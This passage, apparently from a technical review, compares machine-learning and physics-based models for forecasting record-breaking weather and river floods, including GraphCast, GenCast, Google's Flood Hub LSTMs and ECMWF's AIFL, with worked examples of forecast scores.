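The data-driven models generally forecast temperatures that were too low on record-hot days and too high on record-cold days, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. This pattern suggests that their forecasts level off near the old record, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a soft cap. If a forecast levels off near the old record of 38.2 °C, it is about 1 °C too low when the temperature reaches 39.2 °C and 4 °C too low at 42.2 °C. HRES also tended to underestimate heat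 and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

The data-driven models also predicted too few records. A muted forecast can still be useful if a forecaster knows to issue warnings at a lower temperature. To test this, the team shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same number of standard deviations and measured hits and false alarms after each shift. At the same hit rate, a larger share of HRES's record forecasts proved correct than of GraphCast's, for all three kinds of record and at all lead times. A uniform shortfall, which a lower warning threshold could correct, therefore does not fully explain GraphCast's weaker performance.

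Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison in several ways, and HRES stayed ahead in each:

- They used 2018 instead of 2020.
- They kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell, so that one long heatwave could not count many times.
- They defined records by a moving 31-day window, which cut the heat records to 90,471.
- They identified records in ECMWF's operational analysis and tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against it.

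In the last check, the operational version of GraphCast performed worse than HRES, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

The study's 162,751 records represent far fewer independent events, because neighbouring cells often break records in the same heatwave. Records are defined by calendar month, so a record April temperature may be ordinary for July at the same place, and the network's training data may include many examples of it from that season. The team excluded rain because of biases in ERA5's rainfall, did not check the forecasts against weather stations, and tested only models that produce a single forecast.

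### Ensemble forecasts of the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles instead, and their results favour data-driven models. They used the same 2022 forecasts from GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble as in their comparison of average temperature. They also define a record as a value above the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017, but they set a separate threshold for each hour of the day, so an unusually hot night can count.

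The table gives the Brier skill for records three days ahead, relative to the raw IFS ensemble. The next column divides the number of records observed by the number that the forecast probabilities implied, so 1 is ideal and a higher value means too few forecasts. The last column gives the range over lead times from 12 hours to five days:

| Ensemble | Brier skill | Observed / forecast records | Records above every member |
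|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| IFS, post-processed | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| IFS, raw | reference | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The raw IFS ensemble often had no member as hot as the record that followed. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature at noon UTC was higher than in any member of the IFS forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the data-driven ensembles, especially GenCast's, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The data-driven forecasts were not always closer, and for Brussels on the same day they were at first too hot.

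The advantage also varied by region. For records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, GenCast's Brier skill relative to the IFS was only 1 to 2 percent, while WeatherNext 2's was still 9 to 12 percent.

The choice of reference data matters more here than for average temperature. The figures above use ECMWF's operational analysis. Against ERA5, the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, at midnight UTC, but the data-driven models scored better twelve hours later. Much of the data-driven models' loss came from records that appear only in the operational analysis, so the high probabilities the models gave these records count as false alarms against ERA5.

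*ExtremePhysBench* (2026), which scores the physical structure of forecast extremes, found a similar effect for a different physics-based model, GFS. The model's overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3 when the evaluators replaced ERA5 with GFS's own analyses. The data-driven models still scored higher, between 35.5 and 46.0 against ERA5.

Measured against observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent better than the IFS's at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7 and 16 percent better. The advantage therefore holds against station observations, but it is smaller than against the analysis. About half of the station records were higher than every member of the data-driven ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a grid-cell average cannot reproduce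 the hottest spot within the cell.

### Why both studies can be right

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair in two ways. First, GraphCast and similar models estimate the conditional mean, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Second, measuring error only on days when records occurred favors forecasts that are too extreme, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

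An example shows the two effects separately. Suppose that the local record is 40 °C and that 100 summer days start from the same weather pattern. The temperature will reach 41 °C on 20 of those days and 36 °C on the other 80, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hotter.

| Forecast | RMSE, all 100 days | RMSE, 20 record days | Records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 °C every day (the mean) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
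| 41 °C on 20 days picked at random, 36 °C on the rest | 2.8 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 41 °C every day | 4.5 | 0 | 100 |

Forecasting 41 °C every day looks perfect if only the record days are scored, but it has the largest overall error of the three forecasts. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasting the mean gives the lowest overall error but never predicts a record. An ensemble avoids having to choose between these forecasts by giving a 20 percent chance of a record every day, which is all that anyone could know.

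The difference between a mean and a single simulation can therefore explain why GraphCast predicted too few records, but not, by itself, why HRES had smaller errors on them. In the example, the random forecast has a larger squared error than the mean even on the record days, because its scatter adds to the error whatever the outcome, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

The weakness of single-forecast machine-learning models on records is probably real, at least in part, although HRES may have done better on heat records partly because its forecasts were warmer. In 2022, HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80 percent of record cases, often in the top fifth of the ensemble, and a model that is always too warm would gain from a test on heat records alone. But Zhang and colleagues found only a small average bias in HRES, and it also did better on cold and wind records.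 HRES was again more accurate when they scored the cases in which both it and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome.

In Biegert and colleagues' comparison, however, GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative about extremes than HRES, though the comparison used a coarse grid.

The studies also used different physics-based baselines. The raw IFS ensemble of 2022 was a weaker baseline for heat than HRES, because observations fell above all its members far more often than below them. Post-processing removed most of its excess misses, but not the whole gap in Brier score. ECMWF has since given the ensemble a finer grid. Neither study compares a probabilistic data-driven model with HRES using a score that is fair to both.

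HRES beat three single-forecast models on heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020, while two probabilistic models beat the IFS ensemble on heat records in 2022. These results are therefore consistent, but the second covers one variable in one year. Temperature is also the easiest case, since it varies smoothly and offers large samples. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether probabilistic models can forecast unprecedented rain or cyclones. Messori and colleagues excluded this study under their rule against preprints, so they rely almost entirely on tests of single forecasts when they conclude that physics-based models keep the advantage on records.

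The European heatwaves of 2026, which broke national May records in the west and all-time records in several central and northern countries, show how hard it is to judge forecasting models from events alone. Magnusson (2026) reports in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* that short-range AIFS forecasts for London on 26 May and Angers in France on 24 June were warmer than those of the IFS and closer to the observations. The AIFS ensemble also gave a stronger signal five to eight days ahead. The IFS has underestimated peak temperatures in heatwaves for years, and ECMWF has not found out why.

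These examples suggest that data-driven models do not always fall short on records. However, AIFS was too warm over Germany on average that summer, and Gascón's test found many false alarms for heat in mountainous areas. A warm bias helps on record-hot days, so the two heatwave cases cannot show how much of the success came from better prediction.

### Withholding extremes from training

A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove the extremes from the training data. In 2019, Scher and Messori did this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped path. A network trained on the whole path reproduced it almost perfectly, but a network trained without one part of the path performed very poorly in that part.

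Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the same idea on real weather in 2025, using FourCastNet, an early global data-driven model. *FourCastNet* (2022) had shown that the model could predict the rapid fall in central pressure as Hurricane Michael strengthened to category 5, the strongest class. Sun's team trained a version without strong tropical cyclones, and it struggled to predict category 5 storms. Zhang and colleagues add that the forecasts improved substantially when the training data included such storms. The network design could therefore represent them, and the main problem was the missing examples.

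This is strong evidence about FourCastNet, which gives a single forecast on a coarse grid, but a generative model of rainfall gave a different result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which produces artificial storms to extend short rainfall records. StormGen was trained without the most extreme storms, yet it still generated many storms in the excluded range. However, generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting when and where one will strike.

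Sun's team also studied the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which GraphCast and AIFS forecast up to eight days ahead even though it was about twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. The researchers attribute this to storms with similar dynamics in other parts of the world, which were in the training data. They call the effect translocation, to distinguish it from true extrapolation. GraphCast's design may help, because it applies the same small networks everywhere on its mesh, so patterns learned in one region can carry over to another.

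A local record is a weaker test of extrapolation than a global one, because the model may have seen similar values elsewhere in its training data. For example, 41 °C would be a record in London but is common in Baghdad. In Zhang and colleagues' test, however, errors grew steadily as temperatures exceeded the local record by wider margins. Examples from elsewhere therefore seem to help only partly with surface temperature, which also depends on local ground and terrain. A model trained without category 5 storms from any ocean cannot learn from examples elsewhere.

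Developers could add simulated extremes to the training data, since climate models can produce heatwaves and storms more extreme than any in ERA5. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, but Messori and colleagues consider it largely untested for forecasting record-breaking events.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave and the Henan rain

In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America broke national temperature records by several degrees. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but less accurate when errors were combined over the whole region and period. At short lead times HRES had smaller errors, which was not the case in ordinary summers. The researchers interpret this as poor extrapolation by the data-driven models. However, these models predicted the sharp fall in temperature at the end of the heatwave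 better than HRES.

*Extreme Weather Bench* tested the same heatwave with a newer model, AIFS, which was the only data-driven model to predict the event's highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time. None of the data-driven models beat HRES on the event's low temperature, which matters for health warnings because heat is more dangerous when people cannot cool down at night. The benchmark also includes marginal events, which were warm but not extreme, to detect models that forecast too much heat. All the data-driven models beat HRES on those events, so AIFS's success on the peak did not come from overforecasting heat.

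In December 2022, a cold front over the US High Plains lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, data-driven models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the data-driven models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. Schumacher and colleagues, who studied the case, suggest that these models moved the front at the speed typical of past fronts, which would explain their better timing.

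In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national record for rainfall in one hour. According to Li and Zhao (2026), whose study Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast and FuXi both captured the large-scale causes, including strong high pressure over the western Pacific, Typhoon In-Fa and moisture converging on the region. GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than HRES and, in forecasts started a few days before, better predicted how it would develop. HRES was better at predicting the total rainfall. GraphCast's total was too low even in forecasts started when the event began, so a river forecast based on it would have had too little water.

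## Predicting runoff in ungauged catchments

The same storm can send very different amounts of water into two neighbouring rivers, so even a perfect rain forecast is not enough to predict a flood. Process-based river models account for this difference with parameters that modellers fit to gauge records. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that only a few percent of the world's catchments have a gauge. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made prediction in ungauged catchments its central problem for 2003 to 2012, but reported at the end of that decade that much of the success had come in gauged catchments.

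The usual remedy is regionalisation. In 2016, for example, Beck and colleagues fitted a simple model to 1,787 catchments, then ran it elsewhere with the parameters of the ten most similar of those catchments. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviours via machine learning*, attribute the difficulty of such methods to parameters that compensate for one another. Suppose a model calculates how much water the soil can hold as porosity times depth. One metre of soil with a porosity of 0.4 holds 400 mm, and so does 0.8 metres with a porosity of 0.5. Both give the same flow at the gauge, so calibration may produce either pair. A rule for predicting porosity from a soil map is then fitted partly to arbitrary values.

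For data-driven river models, developers train one network on many gauged catchments at once, with weather and catchment properties as inputs and river flow as the output. They then apply the same network to rivers without a gauge, instead of transferring parameters as described above.

### How an LSTM turns weather into flow

Most of these models are LSTMs, which step through the weather one day at a time and carry a memory forward. On day t, the inputs xₜ might be rain, temperature and sunlight. The network also uses its own output from the day before, hₜ₋₁, and its memory from the day before, cₜ₋₁:

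| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | share of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | share of the new information to store |
| Cell input | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | the new information |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | share of the memory to pass on |
| Memory (cell state) | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ | what the network carries to the next day |
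| Output | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) | what the memory contributes today |

Training determines the weights W and U and the constants b. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into a value between −1 and 1. A typical network has hundreds of memory cells, each with its own gates, and a final layer combines their outputs into a river flow. Because each cell's output lies between −1 and 1, the network cannot predict flows above a certain limit, which matters for record floods.

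Suppose that training has led one cell to track snow, and that its memory is 2.00. On a cold, wet day, the forget gate is 0.99, the input gate 0.8 and the cell input 0.5, so the memory rises to 0.99 × 2.00 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.38. The output gate is only 0.05, so the cell outputs just 0.05. On a warm spring day, the forget gate falls to 0.7, the input gate closes and the output gate opens to 0.9. The memory drops to 1.67 and the cell's output rises sharply to 0.84, as meltwater would.

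The memory formula resembles the soil and groundwater stores of a process-based model, which also keep part of yesterday's water and add some of today's. But a standard LSTM has no cells assigned to snow or soil and no equation that conserves water. It has to learn such behaviour from weather and flow records. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the network learns how snow builds up and melts.

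Simpler recurrent networks have trouble with these long delays. During training, the signal that links a flood in May to snow in November shrinks at every step back in time. If it shrinks by 10 percent a day, less than a hundred-millionth remains after 180 days. In an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.999, about 84 percent of the signal that travels through the memory remains over the same period.

### One network for many rivers

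A network given only weather data would predict the same flow for a sandy plain and a rocky slope under the same weather. Developers therefore add fixed catchment attributes, such as area, slope, soil texture, forest cover and average climate. Kratzert and colleagues used 27. The simplest method is to repeat the attributes as inputs alongside each day's weather data.

They also designed a variant in which the attributes alone set the input gate:

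i = σ(W_i × attributes + b_i)

The gate then stays constant for each catchment and determines which memory cells that catchment uses. For instance, a cell that behaves like slow groundwater might have an input gate of 0.9 on the sandy plain and 0.1 on the rocky slope. A storm with a cell input of 0.6 would add 0.54 to that cell on the plain and 0.06 on the slope. After training, Kratzert and colleagues compared the gates across catchments and found that the similarities agreed well with what hydrologists would expect.

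Training on many rivers also requires a different loss. Hydrologists often divide flow by catchment area, which gives it the same unit as rain. Suppose flow measured this way has a standard deviation of 4 mm a day in a wet catchment and 0.4 mm a day in a dry one. Squaring an error of half a standard deviation gives 4 in the wet catchment and 0.04 in the dry one, so ordinary squared error would give dry catchments almost no weight in training. Kratzert and colleagues divide each squared error by (s + 0.1)², where s is the catchment's standard deviation. The two errors then count as 0.24 and 0.16.

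### Two scores for river flow

This loss comes from the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the most common score for simulated river flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(forecast − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

It is a skill score based on squared error, with the river's mean flow as the reference.

The Kling-Gupta efficiency separates three kinds of error. Its modified version is

KGE′ = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (γ − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

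where r is the correlation between forecast and observed flow, and β is the mean forecast flow divided by the mean observed flow. The variability ratio γ compares the standard deviation divided by the mean in the forecast with the same quantity in the observations. All three are 1 for a perfect forecast. The original version compares the standard deviations directly.

Here are two forecasts of a five-day flood, in cubic metres per second:

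| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | NSE | KGE′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 | 30 | | |
| Peak too low | 10 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| One day late | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 | −0.75 | 0.17 |

The squared differences between the observed flows and their mean of 40 add up to 4,000. The forecast with the low peak has squared errors of 100 on day 2 and 900 on day 3, so its NSE is 1 − 1,000/4,000 = 0.75. Its correlation is 0.93, its variability ratio 0.68 and its mean ratio 0.90, which gives a KGE′ of 0.66. The late forecast gets the height of the peak exactly right, but its squared errors add up to 7,000, which is another example of the double penalty.

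A forecast can therefore underestimate the peak by a third and still have a respectable score. Both measures also cover every day of the year, and most days have no flood. A river with a strong seasonal cycle tends to have a high NSE, since even predicting the average flow for each date would beat predicting the annual mean.

### The test on 531 American catchments

The same group ran the LSTM's first major test on ungauged catchments. In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) used about 30 years of daily data from 531 catchments in the United States, ranging from 4 to 2,000 km² and from humid to very dry. The researchers divided the catchments into groups and tested the network on each group after training it only on the others, so it was never tested on a catchment it had been trained on.

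The LSTM reached a median NSE of 0.69 without using local flow data. The Sacramento Soil Moisture Accounting model, a process-based model fitted to each catchment with 15 years of local flow data, reached a median of 0.64, and the US government's National Water Model reached 0.58.

For regionalisation, it is fairer to compare the two approaches when neither has local data. Arsenault, Martel and colleagues (2022) did this for 148 catchments in north-eastern North America, giving an LSTM exactly the same data as a set of process-based models with regionalised parameters. The paper's title states that the LSTM networks "clearly outperform" the traditional models.

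Both tests took place in a region with many gauges, so a test catchment usually had similar catchments in the training data. The 531 catchments also came from a collection chosen for relatively little human influence, which leaves out many large dams and diversions. The networks used records of past weather, so the results measure how well they convert known weather into flow and don't include the weather-forecast error that a real forecast would add.

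### Why more catchments help

Process-based models usually do best when modellers fit them to one catchment, and get worse when a single calibration has to cover many. LSTMs, by contrast, usually do best when trained on many catchments together. Kratzert and colleagues found that one LSTM trained on all 531 gauged catchments in their study outperformed process-based models that other teams had fitted to each catchment separately.

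One reason is that large networks are more flexible than process-based models. A process-based model has a fixed structure and perhaps a dozen parameters, so values chosen to fit both a desert and a rainforest fit neither well. A large network can represent both, and can learn from their differences how soil or climate changes the response to rain. A network trained on a single catchment cannot learn these effects because the catchment's attributes don't vary in its training data.

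Combining records from many rivers also gives a model more examples of rare floods. Thirty-year records from 531 rivers should contain about 320 floods of the 50-year size, although many come from the same storms. If two catchments respond to heavy rain in similar ways, a flood in one can inform forecasts for the other.

The choice of network seems to matter less. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues, 2026) compared a small LSTM with a small transformer on 601 American river reaches. With only local weather and attributes as inputs, both had a median score of 0.56 on a version of NSE rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding weather and river flow from downstream raised the scores to 0.93 for the LSTM and 0.90 for the transformer. But both networks were trained and tested on flow simulated by the National Water Model, not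 measured flow. The team also split the data by time rather than by catchment, which makes the test easier than true prediction without a gauge.

### Floods at 5,680 gauges worldwide

Nearing and colleagues, from Google, ECMWF and other institutions, extended the method to the whole world and tested it on floods. Their model links two LSTMs. The first processes the past 365 days of weather. A small network then uses its final state to set the starting state of the second, which processes forecast weather for the next seven days. The inputs include ECMWF forecasts, the land version of the ERA5 reanalysis (ERA5-Land), rainfall maps based on gauge readings, and satellite estimates of rain. The model uses river-flow measurements only for training and testing, so it can run where there is no river gauge.

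The data cover 5,680 gauges and 152,259 years of records. The team divided the gauges at random into ten groups and tested each group with a network trained only on the other nine. They also excluded the test period and anything within a year of it from training, because the network uses the previous year of weather as input.

They compared the model with version 4 of the physics-based GloFAS. A flood counted as a hit if forecast and observed flow crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. The measures were precision (1 minus the false-alarm ratio), recall (the hit rate) and the F1 score, which combines the two. For same-day estimates, the F1 scores at individual gauges compare as follows:

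| Flood size | Learned model better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 2-year | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5-year | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10-year | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Ties become common for larger floods because each gauge has few such floods. A record of the study's full 38 years contains about four 10-year floods.

The learned model had higher average precision and recall than GloFAS at every return period. Its precision on 5-year floods was about the same as GloFAS's on 1-year floods, and its recall was better. The best-known result is that the learned model's F1 score five days ahead was slightly better than GloFAS's same-day score for 1-year floods, and not significantly different for 2-year and 5-year floods.

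GloFAS had two advantages in this comparison. Its same-day estimates used reanalysis, while the learned model's five-day forecasts depended on predicted weather. ECMWF had also calibrated GloFAS on some of the test rivers and years, and refitting it for every split would have taken too much computing time. At gauges where GloFAS was calibrated, the learned model, without local data, still had about the same Kling-Gupta efficiency and a better NSE, though GloFAS reproduced the variability of flow better.

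The learned model used rain-gauge maps and satellite estimates that GloFAS did not use directly. Part of the difference may therefore come from better rain data rather than from learning. The test also does not compare five-day forecasts from both systems, because the archive of past GloFAS forecasts did not yet cover a full year.

*Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) also compared a hybrid model with GloFAS. Its LSTM takes runoff calculated by ECMWF's physics-based land model and learns how that water reaches the gauge. The hybrid was more accurate overall than GloFAS on unseen catchments and in unseen years. But the two systems used different inputs, calibration scores and sets of gauges, so this test does not show how much of the difference in accuracy came from machine learning either.

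Both global systems still miss many floods. For 5-year floods, GloFAS's average F1 score ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe, and the learned model's ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 0.46 would mean the model caught 46 percent of the floods and 54 percent of its alerts were false.

The thresholds also make the test more lenient about the size of a flood, because the team calculated return periods separately for each model and for the observations. If a 5-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second in the river and 600 in the model, a forecast of 650 counts as a correct alert when the river reaches 1,000. This suits a warning system, which has to identify flows that are unusual for that river, but it gives little information about how high the water will rise.

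### Google's current system

Google turned the 2024 model into a public service, Flood Hub, and has since replaced the model with a second version. Cohen and colleagues trained the new version on nearly 16,000 gauges, up from 5,680, mainly by adding Caravan, an open collection of river data. They also added GraphCast's forecasts of rain and temperature to the inputs, and redesigned the network to remove sudden jumps in forecast flow where one LSTM passed its memory to the other.

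In the new design, a small network first converts each weather product into a list of 20 numbers in a common format, and the model averages the lists. If a satellite product fails to arrive, the model averages the rest, so the forecast can still run. One LSTM then runs through the whole period, past and future, and passes its output every day to a second LSTM, which predicts the flow.

The team tested both versions on about 1,220 catchments with data for 2016 to 2023. "Gauged" here means that the network had trained on other years from the same river, and "ungauged" that it had not:

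| Median NSE seven days ahead | Gauged | Ungauged |
|---|---|---|
| New version without GraphCast | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| New version with GraphCast | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The old version also scored 0.37 on ungauged rivers. The redesigned network and much larger training set therefore did not improve the score until the team added GraphCast. This qualifies the argument that more catchments help. Caravan draws heavily on North America, Europe and Australia, so many of the added rivers may resemble ones the old version was already trained on. The two versions also used different splits for the ungauged test, so a small difference between their scores is hard to interpret.

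Cohen and colleagues report that, on gauged rivers, the new version's forecasts six days ahead were statistically no worse than the old version's same-day estimates. On ungauged rivers, this held only one day ahead. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports a smaller overall gain in lead time, with the new version about as accurate at seven days as the old one was at five.

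The six-day figure drew several objections in the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. Dai Yamazaki asked whether some rivers had been ungauged for the old version and gauged for the new one, in which case part of the gain would come from having local data. Wenzhong Li pointed out that the paper evaluates daily flow with NSE and the components of the Kling-Gupta efficiency but reports no scores for floods. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz made the same criticism and contrasted the paper with the 2024 study, which had scored floods by return period.

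This omission matters because GraphCast improves the forecasts' correlation with observed flow but reduces their variability. Cohen and colleagues attribute the lower variability to smoothing from training on squared error. Konold and Schulz warn that predicted flood peaks may therefore be too low at the long lead times where the new version's reported advantage is greatest. A forecast that gains correlation but loses variability can still score higher on NSE, as the forecast with the low peak showed. Nobody has yet published flood scores that would show whether this system's peaks are too low.

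### AIFL and the shift from reanalysis to forecasts

Like global weather models, river models usually learn from reanalysis but get different inputs when they run live. River models then have to use forecast weather, and if the forecasts contain 20 percent more rain than the reanalysis, a network trained only on the reanalysis may predict floods that don't happen.

*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi et al., 2026) measured this shift at 2,003 catchments by comparing rain in ERA5-Land with rain in one-day IFS forecasts. The typical difference between the two distributions was small, about 4.5 percent of the average rain on a wet day. It exceeded 12 percent in a tenth of the catchments, and the largest differences were mostly in Africa and South America.

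AIFL, short for Artificial Intelligence for Floods, is ECMWF's learned river model. It is a single LSTM that uses 180 days of weather and 203 catchment attributes, and its developers trained it in two stages:

1. They trained it on ERA5-Land weather for 1980 to 2019 in 18,588 catchments from Caravan, to learn how rain becomes river flow.
2. They fine-tuned it on one-day IFS forecasts for 2016 to 2019 in the 2,010 catchments with suitable data.

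In a comparison of training methods, the two-stage model had a median KGE′ of 0.663, against 0.645 for a model trained only on IFS forecasts and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of both sources. The second stage helped mainly at sites where the model had performed poorly. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, for example, it corrected persistent overestimates of flow. The second stage lowered the score at more than half of the test sites, usually slightly, but raised the mean KGE′ from 0.21 to 0.44.

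In the final test, from January 2021 to September 2024, AIFL had a median KGE′ of 0.66 and a median NSE of 0.53. Taccari and colleagues mention a median of 0.70 for GloFAS, but that figure is based on different stations and on reanalysis weather data. At 1,218 stations shared with Google's earlier model, AIFL had a median KGE′ of 0.636, compared with 0.678 for Google's model. AIFL did better in 55 percent of catchments smaller than 1,000 km², and Google's model did better in most of the larger ones.

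All 2,003 test sites had gauges, and AIFL had trained on earlier data from them, so its scores do not measure how well it predicts flow in ungauged rivers. The team held back 50 catchments while designing the network, but considers that sample too small for firm conclusions.

The score of 0.66 is also for predictions that used weather forecast one day ahead. With ten-day weather forecasts, the median KGE′ fell to 0.215, and the median NSE was already negative beyond five days. Most of the loss came from lower correlation, since the average flow and its variability hardly changed. The decline may be less steep in practice, because the team appears to have replaced the weather data with forecasts throughout the 180-day window, whereas a live forecast would have better data for past days.

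### AIFL's missed floods

Taccari and colleagues scored floods with two kinds of threshold. One method compares AIFL's forecasts with return levels from its own long simulation, as Nearing and colleagues did. The other compares forecast and observed flow with the same levels, taken from the gauge record:

| Flood size | Hit rate, own levels | False-alarm ratio, own levels | Hit rate, gauge levels | False-alarm ratio, gauge levels |
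|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 2-year | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

With its own levels, AIFL raised few false alarms but missed most floods, including 86 percent of 5-year floods. With the gauge's levels, it caught more floods, but more than half of its alerts were false. The zeros for false alarms in the rarer classes don't show skill, because the hit rate was also zero, which suggests that the model issued hardly any alerts of that size.

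The test period should have contained roughly 370 floods at the 20-year level across all sites, so a shortage of events does not explain the result. The loss is a likelier cause, because squared error favours forecasts with peaks that are too low. AIFL's own 10-year and 20-year levels average about 90 percent of the observed ones. The scoring also required forecast and flood to fall on the same day, so a flood forecast one day late counted as both a miss and a false alarm. Nearing and colleagues allowed two days, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

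Two published summaries of these results are too favourable. The paper's conclusion states that AIFL detected a third of 50-year floods, but its table gives a hit rate of zero. *ECMWF's AIFL (2026)*, an article for general readers, reports zero false alarms for return periods of up to 50 years, but the paper gives a figure of about 15 percent for return periods of up to five years.

How severe a flood is rated depends heavily on the thresholds used, as Storm Henk showed when it flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024. At Straimont, on a river that drains 182 km², AIFL gave a clear flood signal six days before the peak. Early forecasts put the peak at about 50 cubic metres per second, and the river reached 57. ECMWF's article calls this roughly a 20-year flood, which is correct by AIFL's own thresholds. By the gauge record, it was about a 5-year flood. The ratings differ because AIFL's thresholds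 at this site are up to 30 percent too low.

AIFL's streamflow forecasts also depended on the rain forecast. AIFL missed the flood in the forecast issued on 27 December, when the IFS predicted too little rain. In the forecasts issued from 1 to 3 January, it predicted about 70 cubic metres per second for 4 January, but the river was already falling by then and carried 53.

### Where gauges are missing

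Researchers can test an "ungauged" forecast only where a gauge exists, by withholding that gauge's data from the model. The results therefore describe rivers in gauged regions better than the rivers that most need the method. Nearing and colleagues found that a country's gross domestic product correlates strongly with the amount of public river data it provides. Almost 90 percent of the 1.8 billion people exposed to floods live in low- and middle-income countries.

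A random split also makes the test easier, because a withheld gauge may have neighbours in the training data, perhaps on the same river. Nearing and colleagues ran harder tests that withheld whole river systems, climate zones or continents, but their headline results come from the random split.

AIFL's median KGE′ is lowest in Africa, where results also vary most from river to river. Many African rivers in the test are dry for long periods and then rise sharply, which is hard for any model to predict. Nearing and colleagues report that their model's forecasts in Africa were nearly as good as existing forecasts in Europe, but they found no significant improvement over GloFAS in Africa for 1-year floods.

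They also tried to predict from catchment attributes where their model would do well. A classifier correctly predicted whether a river's score would be above or below average in 73 percent of cases. It was much worse at predicting which system would do better, and wrongly picked the learned model at 70 percent of the gauges where GloFAS was better. Forecasters on an ungauged river therefore have some indication of how far to trust the learned model, but little help in deciding which system to use.

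Google Research says that Flood Hub covers river basins that are home to 700 million people in more than 150 countries. It also offers researchers close to 250,000 forecast points in places where data are scarce. In *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, Google Research describes these additional forecasts as unvalidated and intended for experts.

Recent records are scarce even in well-gauged countries. The number of active stations in Caravan drops sharply after 2015 because many of the national collections that supply it end by 2018 or 2019. As a result, AIFL was trained on 18,588 catchments but could be tested on only 2,003, most of them relatively large.

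### Dams and large rivers

Dams disrupt the relationship between rain and flow that these networks learn. For the same rain and catchment attributes, the flow downstream can depend on how much free space a reservoir has. If a flood brings in 500 cubic metres per second more than the operators release, a reservoir with 50 million cubic metres of free space can hold the excess for about 28 hours. With 5 million, it fills in less than three hours, and the flood continues downstream.

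The fixed attributes include the volume and area of reservoirs, so a network can learn the average effect of reservoirs on flow. On a gauged river, it can also learn from past flow how operators usually run them. On an ungauged river, it has no flow record to learn from and no data on how full the reservoir is. Cohen and colleagues found that their new version improved less on ungauged rivers with more lakes and reservoirs, and traced this to the river model rather than to GraphCast. LISFLOOD represents reservoirs explicitly in its river network, but modellers still have to estimate how operators run them.

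Large catchments pose a related problem because Google's models and AIFL average the weather over everything upstream of the gauge. The largest catchment in the 2024 study covered 4.7 million km². An average of 10 mm can mean light rain everywhere or a violent storm over one tributary, and the water would reach the gauge at different times in the two cases. Nearing and colleagues found that their model generally did better in smaller catchments, and they suggested modelling the parts of a large catchment separately and routing the water between them.

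Local records could help with both problems, but many national services do not share theirs. In 2026, Google released the code for its river model so that these services can train it on their own data without sharing it. Google had tested the software with the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience*.

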